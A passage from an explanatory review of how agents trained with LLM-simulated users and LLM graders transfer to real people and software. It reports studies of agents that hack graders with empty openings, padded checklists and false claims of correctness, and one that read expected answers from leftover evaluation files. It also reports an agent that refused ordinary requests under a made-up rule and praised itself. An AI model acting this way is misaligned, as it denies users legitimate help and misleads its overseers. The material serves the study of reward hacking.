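so that the simulator ranks the worse policy higher. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The theorem says that such a pair exists, not that training will end up with the wrong member of it.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt simulators of a four-legged robot from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which contained a fall. The simulators predicted other recordings accurately. But walking policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes and in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. The failed policies had moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those reached by a policy that worked.

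A software simulator can have the same gap if it is trained only on sessions from competent agents. DreamGym's recordings for WebArena began with successful sessions from the best agents on a public leaderboard. Chen and colleagues added sessions from an agent that acted at random, which should give the simulator more examples of failure.

### What a test on real software adds

Changing the simulator would not reliably expose the calendar error, because all seven models in *EnvSimBench* tend to leave out the same kind of change. An agent that never checks for conflicts might do equally well with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but it fails on a real calendar, which keeps the first meeting. Success on real software therefore shows that a gain is not limited to language-model simulators, which testing on more of those simulators cannot show.

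The Qwen team goes further and argues that tests in real environments eliminate the concern that agents improved by exploiting simulator artefacts. Those tests do establish that the measured gain is real. But an agent could learn a useful skill and a harmful shortcut in the same training run, and the final score would reflect only the net effect. The team detected the change in page-opening by counting tool calls.

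Simulated people are a harder case than simulated tools. A calendar has one correct reply to each command, so researchers can find a simulator's error and add the missing rule to its prompt, but there is no single correct reply for a simulated person to give. An agent also has more to exploit in a simulated person, because a simulated customer may give in to a phrase that would annoy a real one, while a real database accepts or rejects a command however politely the agent words it.

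Search agents and assistants also learn different skills. ZeroSearch's agent could learn from invented documents because Google supplied the facts at test time. An assistant that learns to help an unusually patient, articulate simulated user has no similar help when it meets a real one. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a basic role-player improved in simulation, but people did not find it better.

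## Agents that learn to please the language model that grades them

An agent tested with a new simulated user but the same grader can still show false progress, because it may have learned what the grading model scores highly rather than how to do the task better. This may be one reason why people saw no improvement in the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a basic role-player.

### The rise and fall of true quality

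Before developers used LLMs for much of the grading, they relied on reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes such a score very high. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model to earn a high score from a small reward model, and tracked its score from the large one as well.

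The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fits the large model's score:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in true quality since the start of training, and d measures how far the policy has moved. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained policy π and the original policy π₀ give to the trained policy's answers y:

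d² = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. True quality peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1) from the original policy. In a hypothetical case with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and falls back to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. A penalty for moving away from the original policy worked like stopping training early, and did not improve the true quality reached at a given distance.

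Random grading errors alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the grader's score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Of each extra point that training gains, the share that is real is then

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

or half, if the two vary equally. Quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that something else was at work. One candidate is that training leads the agent to unusual answers, where the grader's errors all point in the same direction.

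*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on pairs of answers without a reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

### LLM graders with checklists

A grader often scores answers to open-ended questions against a checklist of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the agent's answers to a separate set of questions.

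Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72% by step 600. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. Claude's score fell more steeply on science questions, from 67.5% to about 46%.

If GPT-4o-mini were only more lenient by a fixed amount, the two curves would be parallel. The answers suggest a real decline, although Claude's errors could also have changed along with the agent's style. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length.

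In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested whether a better training grader prevents a model from learning to please its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

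Part of that rise could occur without exploitation. Once an agent stops improving, it deserves few new credits, so a larger share of those it receives comes from the grader's random errors. However, between steps 200 and 450, the medical agent trained with GPT-4o-mini also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

The graders typically erred by crediting a criterion when the answer met only part of it, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same.

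Even a grader that applies the checklist correctly can mislead. The panel preferred the medical agent trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained agent's answers were more complete, but much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults. Testing with a different grader but the same checklist would not reveal this problem.

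### Mathematics, where the right answer is known

Software can check the answer to a school mathematics problem, so no second grader is needed to measure true quality. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K problems for 150 to 250 steps. The grader saw the problem and the agent's solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter agent after 150 steps, on 200 new problems:

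| Grader in training | Answers accepted, before → after (%) | Answers correct, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, Wang found that the small agent ended at 32%. This suggests that the grader caused the collapse to 2% and 9%, but not the flat result in the last row. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent gained 5.4 points with the correct-answer reward but did not clearly improve with any grader.

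The wrong answers that graders accepted were mostly fluent solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted one in which the agent correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Training on a grader's reward can also improve accuracy greatly before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base graded its own solutions to the same kind of problem, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the correct answers. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Wang's agents had trained on 2,000 worked solutions before reinforcement learning, which may be why they had less to gain from a grader.

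A weakness in the grader does harm only if the agent comes across it, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the agent already shows occasionally. In one 300-step run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the agent produced the kind of answer under study 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the grader, which served as the experiment's positive control.

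### Quirks that several graders share

Graders from different companies can share quirks, as simulated users can. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a widely shared quirk that they discovered when a training run collapsed. The agent's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of generic openings that announced a solution without giving one. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked them correct even though it had the right answer for comparison.

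They then gave ten such empty responses to other graders. On a set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time on average, Llama-3-70B 66%, GPT-4o 10%, and Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 less than 1%. Retesting the collapsed agent with Llama-3-70B would therefore have suggested that its skill transferred well, while retesting it with Claude 4 would have revealed the collapse.

When a model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing to one grader, they can also become more convincing to others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Graders not used in the training also accepted more of its wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate for these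 rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%.

This is close to a worst case because the answer format left the agent little room to reason. The grader's acceptance rate can exceed the agent's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the agent could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap was only 8.6 points.

The most extreme example comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained several agents on general requests for up to 1,200 steps, using graders trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores. When the graders scored without reasoning first, the agents earned nearly full marks from them, but GPT-OSS-120B's own score collapsed. Both scores rose when the graders reasoned first.

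In the second result, a Llama-3.1-8B agent learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with a rule it had made up, and praise its own response. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. GPT-OSS-120B still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. Without reading the answers, one could mistake this result for successful transfer.

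The training graders had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and may have picked up its weakness. When the graders weren't trained on that reasoning, agents no longer scored well with GPT-OSS-120B. Shared training can't fully explain this, though, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing tasks of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the Llama agent scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

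### Graders and people on the same conversations

A person would notice at once that such an agent refuses to work. In ordinary conversations, graders differ from people in less obvious ways. Zhou and colleagues had human participants play the customer in τ-bench conversations, then had both the participant and GPT-5.1 rate each one. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale and its overall score by 18%. Its ratings were also too high on whether people would use the agent again, but slightly too low on whether the agent had completed the task.

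A constant overestimate would do no harm in GRPO, because only differences in reward within a group of conversations matter. An error that depends on what the agent does can distort training. If GPT-5.1 rates nearly every reply as natural, an agent gets almost no extra reward for sounding less robotic. If GPT-5.1 overrates long or confident replies, training will produce more of them.

Some LLM graders' ratings agree closely with people's. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three of the researchers rated how harmful 150 responses were, and an LLM grader's ratings agreed with theirs almost as closely as theirs agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But agreement on one sample can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader that matched human labels in 80% of cases on the 15 software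 projects used to tune its instructions, but in 51.9% of cases on the full set of 54.

A grader can agree closely with another on existing answers and still be unreliable in training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, one grader used a checklist without reasoning and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly better than their 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader did. Agents trained with the checklist grader still ended with high rewards but poor scores from GPT-OSS-120B. The answers used to measure agreement included none of the strange ones that training later produced.

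### Several graders at once

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judgments of four models from different families, which should help if each model has different weaknesses. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as the reward rose.

Zhou tried a stricter rule, under which three graders from different families all had to accept an answer. Before training, they individually accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted 24% of them (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76), but they accepted 44% because all three tended to accept the same wrong answers. When this joint verdict was the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73% on a smaller test set. The share accepted by a fourth grader, which had no role in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

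Varying the grading criteria had a modest effect. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped about half of the checklist criteria at each step so that no single trick would work every time. This raised Claude's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

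Changing the grading procedure helped much more in Zhou's experiment. The grader still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before judging, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A grader that follows this second procedure faithfully accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The method requires a grader that can solve the task and an answer that can be compared exactly. In a programming test, it made the weakest grader slightly worse.

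### Separate test graders and final-state checks

Testing with a different grader from the one used in training shows when to stop training, though it does not prevent exploitation. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, stopping when Claude's score peaked would have kept a score of 31.2%, higher than the average late in training with any of their changes to the checklist. GPT-4o-mini's score did not show when to stop. The test grader should come from a different model family than the training grader and should not have supplied any of its training data. Someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

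Replacing the grader with a check of the final result removes the incentive to sound convincing to the grader. On τ-bench, flattery and confident wording don't raise the score unless they change what the customer does. But the check is a narrow measure. Zhou and colleagues found that people gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality to conversations that passed it and conversations that failed it.

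Such checks also need protection from the agent. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, and one agent read the expected answer in them.

A few tasks with known answers can help even when most tasks have none. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the grader the correct answer in 10% of training prompts, accuracy no longer collapsed. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Relying on this alone is risky, though, because the grader in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run had the correct answer every time.

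### Changing the simulator and the grader separately

Suppose an agent trained with simulator A and grader G. To find out how much it depends on each, a two-by-two design adds simulator B and grader H and tests all four combinations. In this invented example, each number is the agent's gain over the untrained agent under the same conditions:

| | Grader G | Grader H |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 30 | 18 |
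| Simulator B | 22 | 10 |

Changing the grader lowers the score by 12 points with either simulator, and changing the simulator lowers it by 8 points with either grader. The agent therefore depends on both, and somewhat more on the grader. An experimenter who had only the first and last cells would see a 20-point loss and might blame all of it on the simulator.

The two effects do not always add up. An agent might learn to make simulator A thank it repeatedly, while grader G gives extra credit for a grateful customer. The trick needs both, so changing either one removes it. The gains might then be 30 in the first cell and 20 in the other three. Each change costs 10 points by itself, and so do both together. The difference between the effects,

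(30 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 10

is the part of the gain that exists only with that pair of models. In the first example, the same calculation gives (30 − 18) − (22 − 10) = 0.

Grader H can score the stored conversations with simulator A, so half of the design needs no new conversations. Comparing the graders takes more care, because a gain of 18 points from H may reflect as much improvement as 30 from G if H uses a narrower range of scores. Measuring how often each grader chooses the trained agent over the untrained one puts both on the same scale.

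Researchers who test agents with people often replace both the simulated user and the model grader without saying so. In simulation, Suh and colleagues used one model to write the messages and others to grade, but in their test with people, the participants wrote the messages and chose the better reply. To find out which change mattered, the researchers could have had their original graders score the conversations with people, and had people judge the simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues collected both human and GPT-5.1 ratings of conversations with people, but for a fixed agent that had not trained with either.

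The experiments on graders described above involve no simulated user, so they vary only the grader. LOGIGEN varies only the simulated user, since a database check sets the reward whichever model plays the customer. In the persuasion task used by Phan and colleagues, the simulated user's report is the score, so the user and the grader cannot be varied separately. To do that, an experimenter would need a separate grader to read the conversation and estimate the change of opinion.

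## What stable transfer can and cannot rule out

Suppose a researcher has ruled out the grader as the source of an agent's gain, for instance by using a database check, and then replaces the simulator. The gain either shrinks or holds. It still has three possible explanations: a general skill, a quirk of the training simulator, or a quirk that many language models share.

### When the gain shrinks

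A smaller gain in a new simulator suggests that the agent depended on its old one, unless the new one is just harder or doesn't play its role properly. Comparing the agent with one trained in the new simulator helps show whether the new simulator is harder. For example, Bao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with a fully audible customer. Its ToolWOZ score fell when some of the customer's sentences went missing, but it almost matched the score of an agent trained under that condition, so the harder conversations explain the drop.

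Their 2-billion-parameter agent, by contrast, fell 11.2 points to 63.7% when 40% of the sentences were missing. One trained with sentences missing reached 72.0%, so about 8 of the 11 lost points seem to reflect a lack of such training, although chance differences between training runs could account for much of that.

The second exception can be just as large. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that a τ²-bench agent succeeded in 61% of conversations with people but only 22% with UserLM, a learned simulator. An analysis attributed 75% of the failures with UserLM to the simulated customer, compared with 21% for human customers. Without the failures caused by the customer or the test environment, the success rates were 70% and 75%. Most of the 39-point difference therefore came from UserLM playing the customer badly. A model can even refuse the role altogether, as Claude Opus 5 did in the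 persuasion task.

### When the gain holds

An invented example shows how much a stable result can change a researcher's beliefs. Before the test, the researcher assigns a probability of 0.50 to general skill, 0.25 to a quirk of one model, and 0.25 to a quirk shared across models as the main source of an agent's gain. The agent then keeps its gain when another company's assistant model simulates the environment. Suppose this outcome has a probability of 0.9 if the agent learned a general skill, 0.1 if it learned a quirk of one model, and 0.8 if it learned a shared quirk.

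Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the outcome and divides by the total, which is

0.50 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.675

The probability that the gain reflects general skill is now 0.45 / 0.675, or about 0.67. The probability that it comes from a quirk of one model has fallen to 0.04, which nearly rules that explanation out, but the probability that it comes from a shared quirk has risen slightly, to 0.30. If the gain had disappeared instead, the probability of a quirk of one model would have risen to 0.69.

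The 0.8 matters most here. If it were below about 0.63, stable performance would also count against a shared quirk. The next table repeats the calculation for new partners that are less likely to have the quirk, with the other figures unchanged:

| New partner | Chance of a stable gain under a shared quirk | General skill afterwards | Quirk of one model afterwards | Shared quirk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
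| Another assistant model | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Learned simulator | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| People | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding more assistant models helps very little. Each stable result with another assistant model multiplies the odds of general skill over a shared quirk by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, while a stable result with people multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Even if each assistant model provided independent evidence, it would take about 19 of them to match one test with people.

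### How much language models have in common

The most relevant evidence concerns models that play users. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, a blog post about Stanford's HumanLM project, Wu and Khatua compared real comments on Reddit posts with comments written by GPT-4o-mini. They measured how predictable each set was to an unrelated model, Qwen3-8B, by the average log probability it assigned to each token. GPT-4o-mini's comments were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own comments. Real comments were mostly far less predictable, and their predictability varied much more.

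They also used GRPO to train one user simulator on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for resembling the response in the data. The reward climbed steadily on the synthetic data and barely moved on the real data. A researcher who saw only the synthetic result would have thought the method worked. Predictability is a rough measure of shared habits, though, because slang and typing errors lower it as much as unusual opinions do.

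*TRACER* (2026) identifies some of the habits in simulated users based on Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, which failed to pass as human for much the same reasons. Their text lacked human imperfections, such as typos and unfinished sentences, in 94 to 99% of the cases, and they gave too much information at once in 78 to 87%.

Simulators don't share every fault. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, playing a customer, expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, compared with 7.3% for humans and 3.0% for UserLM-8b. An agent that had learned to exploit a customer's hesitation might therefore pass a test with other assistant models as the customer but fail with UserLM-8b.

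The evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each. They converted the replies to vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models' replies was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

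Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two replies to the same request will look similar on this measure. Even replies that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. The original study also lacked a comparison with people.

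Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did make that comparison. They asked seven models from different developers and 102 people to think of creative uses for objects such as a fork. The average distance between answers (1 minus their cosine similarity) was 0.459 for two models and 0.738 for two people. When they counted only one-word answers, to remove differences in style, the figures were 0.708 and 0.850. Five Llama models were on average about as far apart (0.441) as models from different developers (0.445), so choosing models from different families made almost no difference.

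### Shared mistakes

Studies of shared mistakes cover more models but are less direct, because most use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Accurate models had the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

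Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same answer, and c_exp is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. In the study, κ rose with the models' ability, so replacing one strong simulator with another may be a weaker test than it was with earlier models.

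Correlated mistakes also reduce what a group of models can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as this number of independent judges:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges (k = 9) with a correlation of φ = 0.391 are equivalent to about n = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 for groups of ten people. Pairs of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.389, only slightly below that of pairs from the same family, which was roughly 0.44.

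Other studies find a larger benefit from mixing families. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that read images and text, the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a lower correlation may not help much. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false statement at the rate

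p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Using one method of reading models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation ρ of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With both rates at 20%, that difference in ρ reduces shared acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The actual rate of shared acceptances was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with a second method it was slightly higher across families.

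None of these correlations can be used directly as the chance that two simulators share a quirk in the invented example, because answering a question wrongly is different from giving in to an agent's phrasing. Models may also share more failures on open-ended tasks than multiple-choice tests reveal. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found some open-ended mathematics and coding problems that all 67 models tested got wrong, but almost no such multiple-choice questions, where a guess can be right.

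### Regularities that people share

Models may also behave alike because they have all learned something true about people or tasks. An agent that relies on such a regularity has learned a real skill. For example, if every simulated customer gives the order number when asked, and real customers do too, the agent has learned something useful by learning to ask for it.

Schaeffer and colleagues make this point about the metaphor of time as a river, which appeared in 80.5% of replies from 15 models. It is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may use it often because people do. The task itself can also lead models to make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive, and people might well choose it too.

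But difficult questions do not explain most of the overlap. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In Kohli's study, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72% of the time on the main dataset, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges. Across the three datasets, differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of this shortfall.

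For simulated customers, comparing them directly with people is more useful than either argument. Zhou and colleagues classed 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns as polite, compared with 15.3% of human turns. An agent that needs a polite customer is therefore relying on a quirk of the simulator, even if many other models share it.

### A stronger test

A better experiment would move the agent through partners that resemble its training simulator less and less, keeping the tasks and the grader fixed and measuring the gain over the untrained agent at each step. The point at which the gain disappears then narrows down the explanation:

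| Where the gain first disappears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Another model from the same family | Quirk of one model |
| Assistant models from other companies | Quirk of one model family |
| Simulators trained on human text | Habit common to assistant models |
| People or real tools | Habit common to all the simulators |
| Nowhere | General skill, at least for the people, tools and tasks tested |

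The third step is the hardest to interpret, because simulators trained on human text often deviate from their assigned task. Researchers therefore need to check how closely a simulator resembles people before using it in the test.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, propose checks at three levels, based on real sessions in which people worked with agents on things such as websites and games:

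- Ranking: do the simulated users' reactions put a set of agents in the same order as real users' reactions do?
- Population: do the simulated users as a group behave like real ones, for example in how often they report faults and how they respond to errors?
- Session: does each simulated user keep the goal, requirements and manner of the particular person it represents?

They tested these checks by planting ten faults in a simulator, such as favouring one agent, approving broken work or pursuing a different goal. Three earlier sets of measures caught five or six of the faults, and the behavioural index from Zhou and colleagues caught none. The new checks caught all ten, but their designers also chose the faults.

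A fault that affects every session is easier to catch than an occasional one. When up to half of the simulated sessions came from users told to approve broken work, the new population scores did not distinguish the mixture from a set of sound sessions. Such a simulator could pass the check and still train an agent to deliver broken work, because reinforcement learning can strengthen behavior that is rewarded only occasionally.

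The researchers then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions, with 100 as the best possible score. Sonnet 5, Terra and Luna are general-purpose models given a profile of the real user:

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 with profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Terra with profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
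| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator was best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's ranking of nine agents had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real ranking, so it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. MIMESIS came last overall, although it had matched human success rates on τ-bench better than GPT-5.5 did. In these tests it received only the agent's text, while much of the work was in files. Researchers therefore have to check a simulator's resemblance to people on the kind of task used in the transfer test.

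The transcripts also show simulated users behaving in ways an agent could exploit. One that had asked for a logo and a banner replied "perfect" both to an agent that delivered the image files and to one that supplied only prompts for making them elsewhere. Another simulated user found the programming error for the agent and dictated the fix, whereas the real user had only described what was going wrong.

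Phan and colleagues recommend judging training simulators both by how faithfully they simulate people and by how well the agents trained with them transfer.

### Repeated training and tests with people

A study should train several agents in each simulator so that one lucky run does not decide the result. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two simulators has a standard error of 4.2 points with one agent each and 1.9 points with five each. Testing the same two agents on more conversations cannot reduce the error that comes from variation between training runs.

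The final step needs enough people to detect a realistic gain. If training raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, a study would need about 350 conversations with each agent, untrained and trained, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having people attempt the same tasks with both agents can lower that number.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then testing them with people on a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Even then, the result applies only to people like the participants. In their study, these were mostly English-speaking Americans playing customers, and a real customer who has lost a parcel may be less patient.
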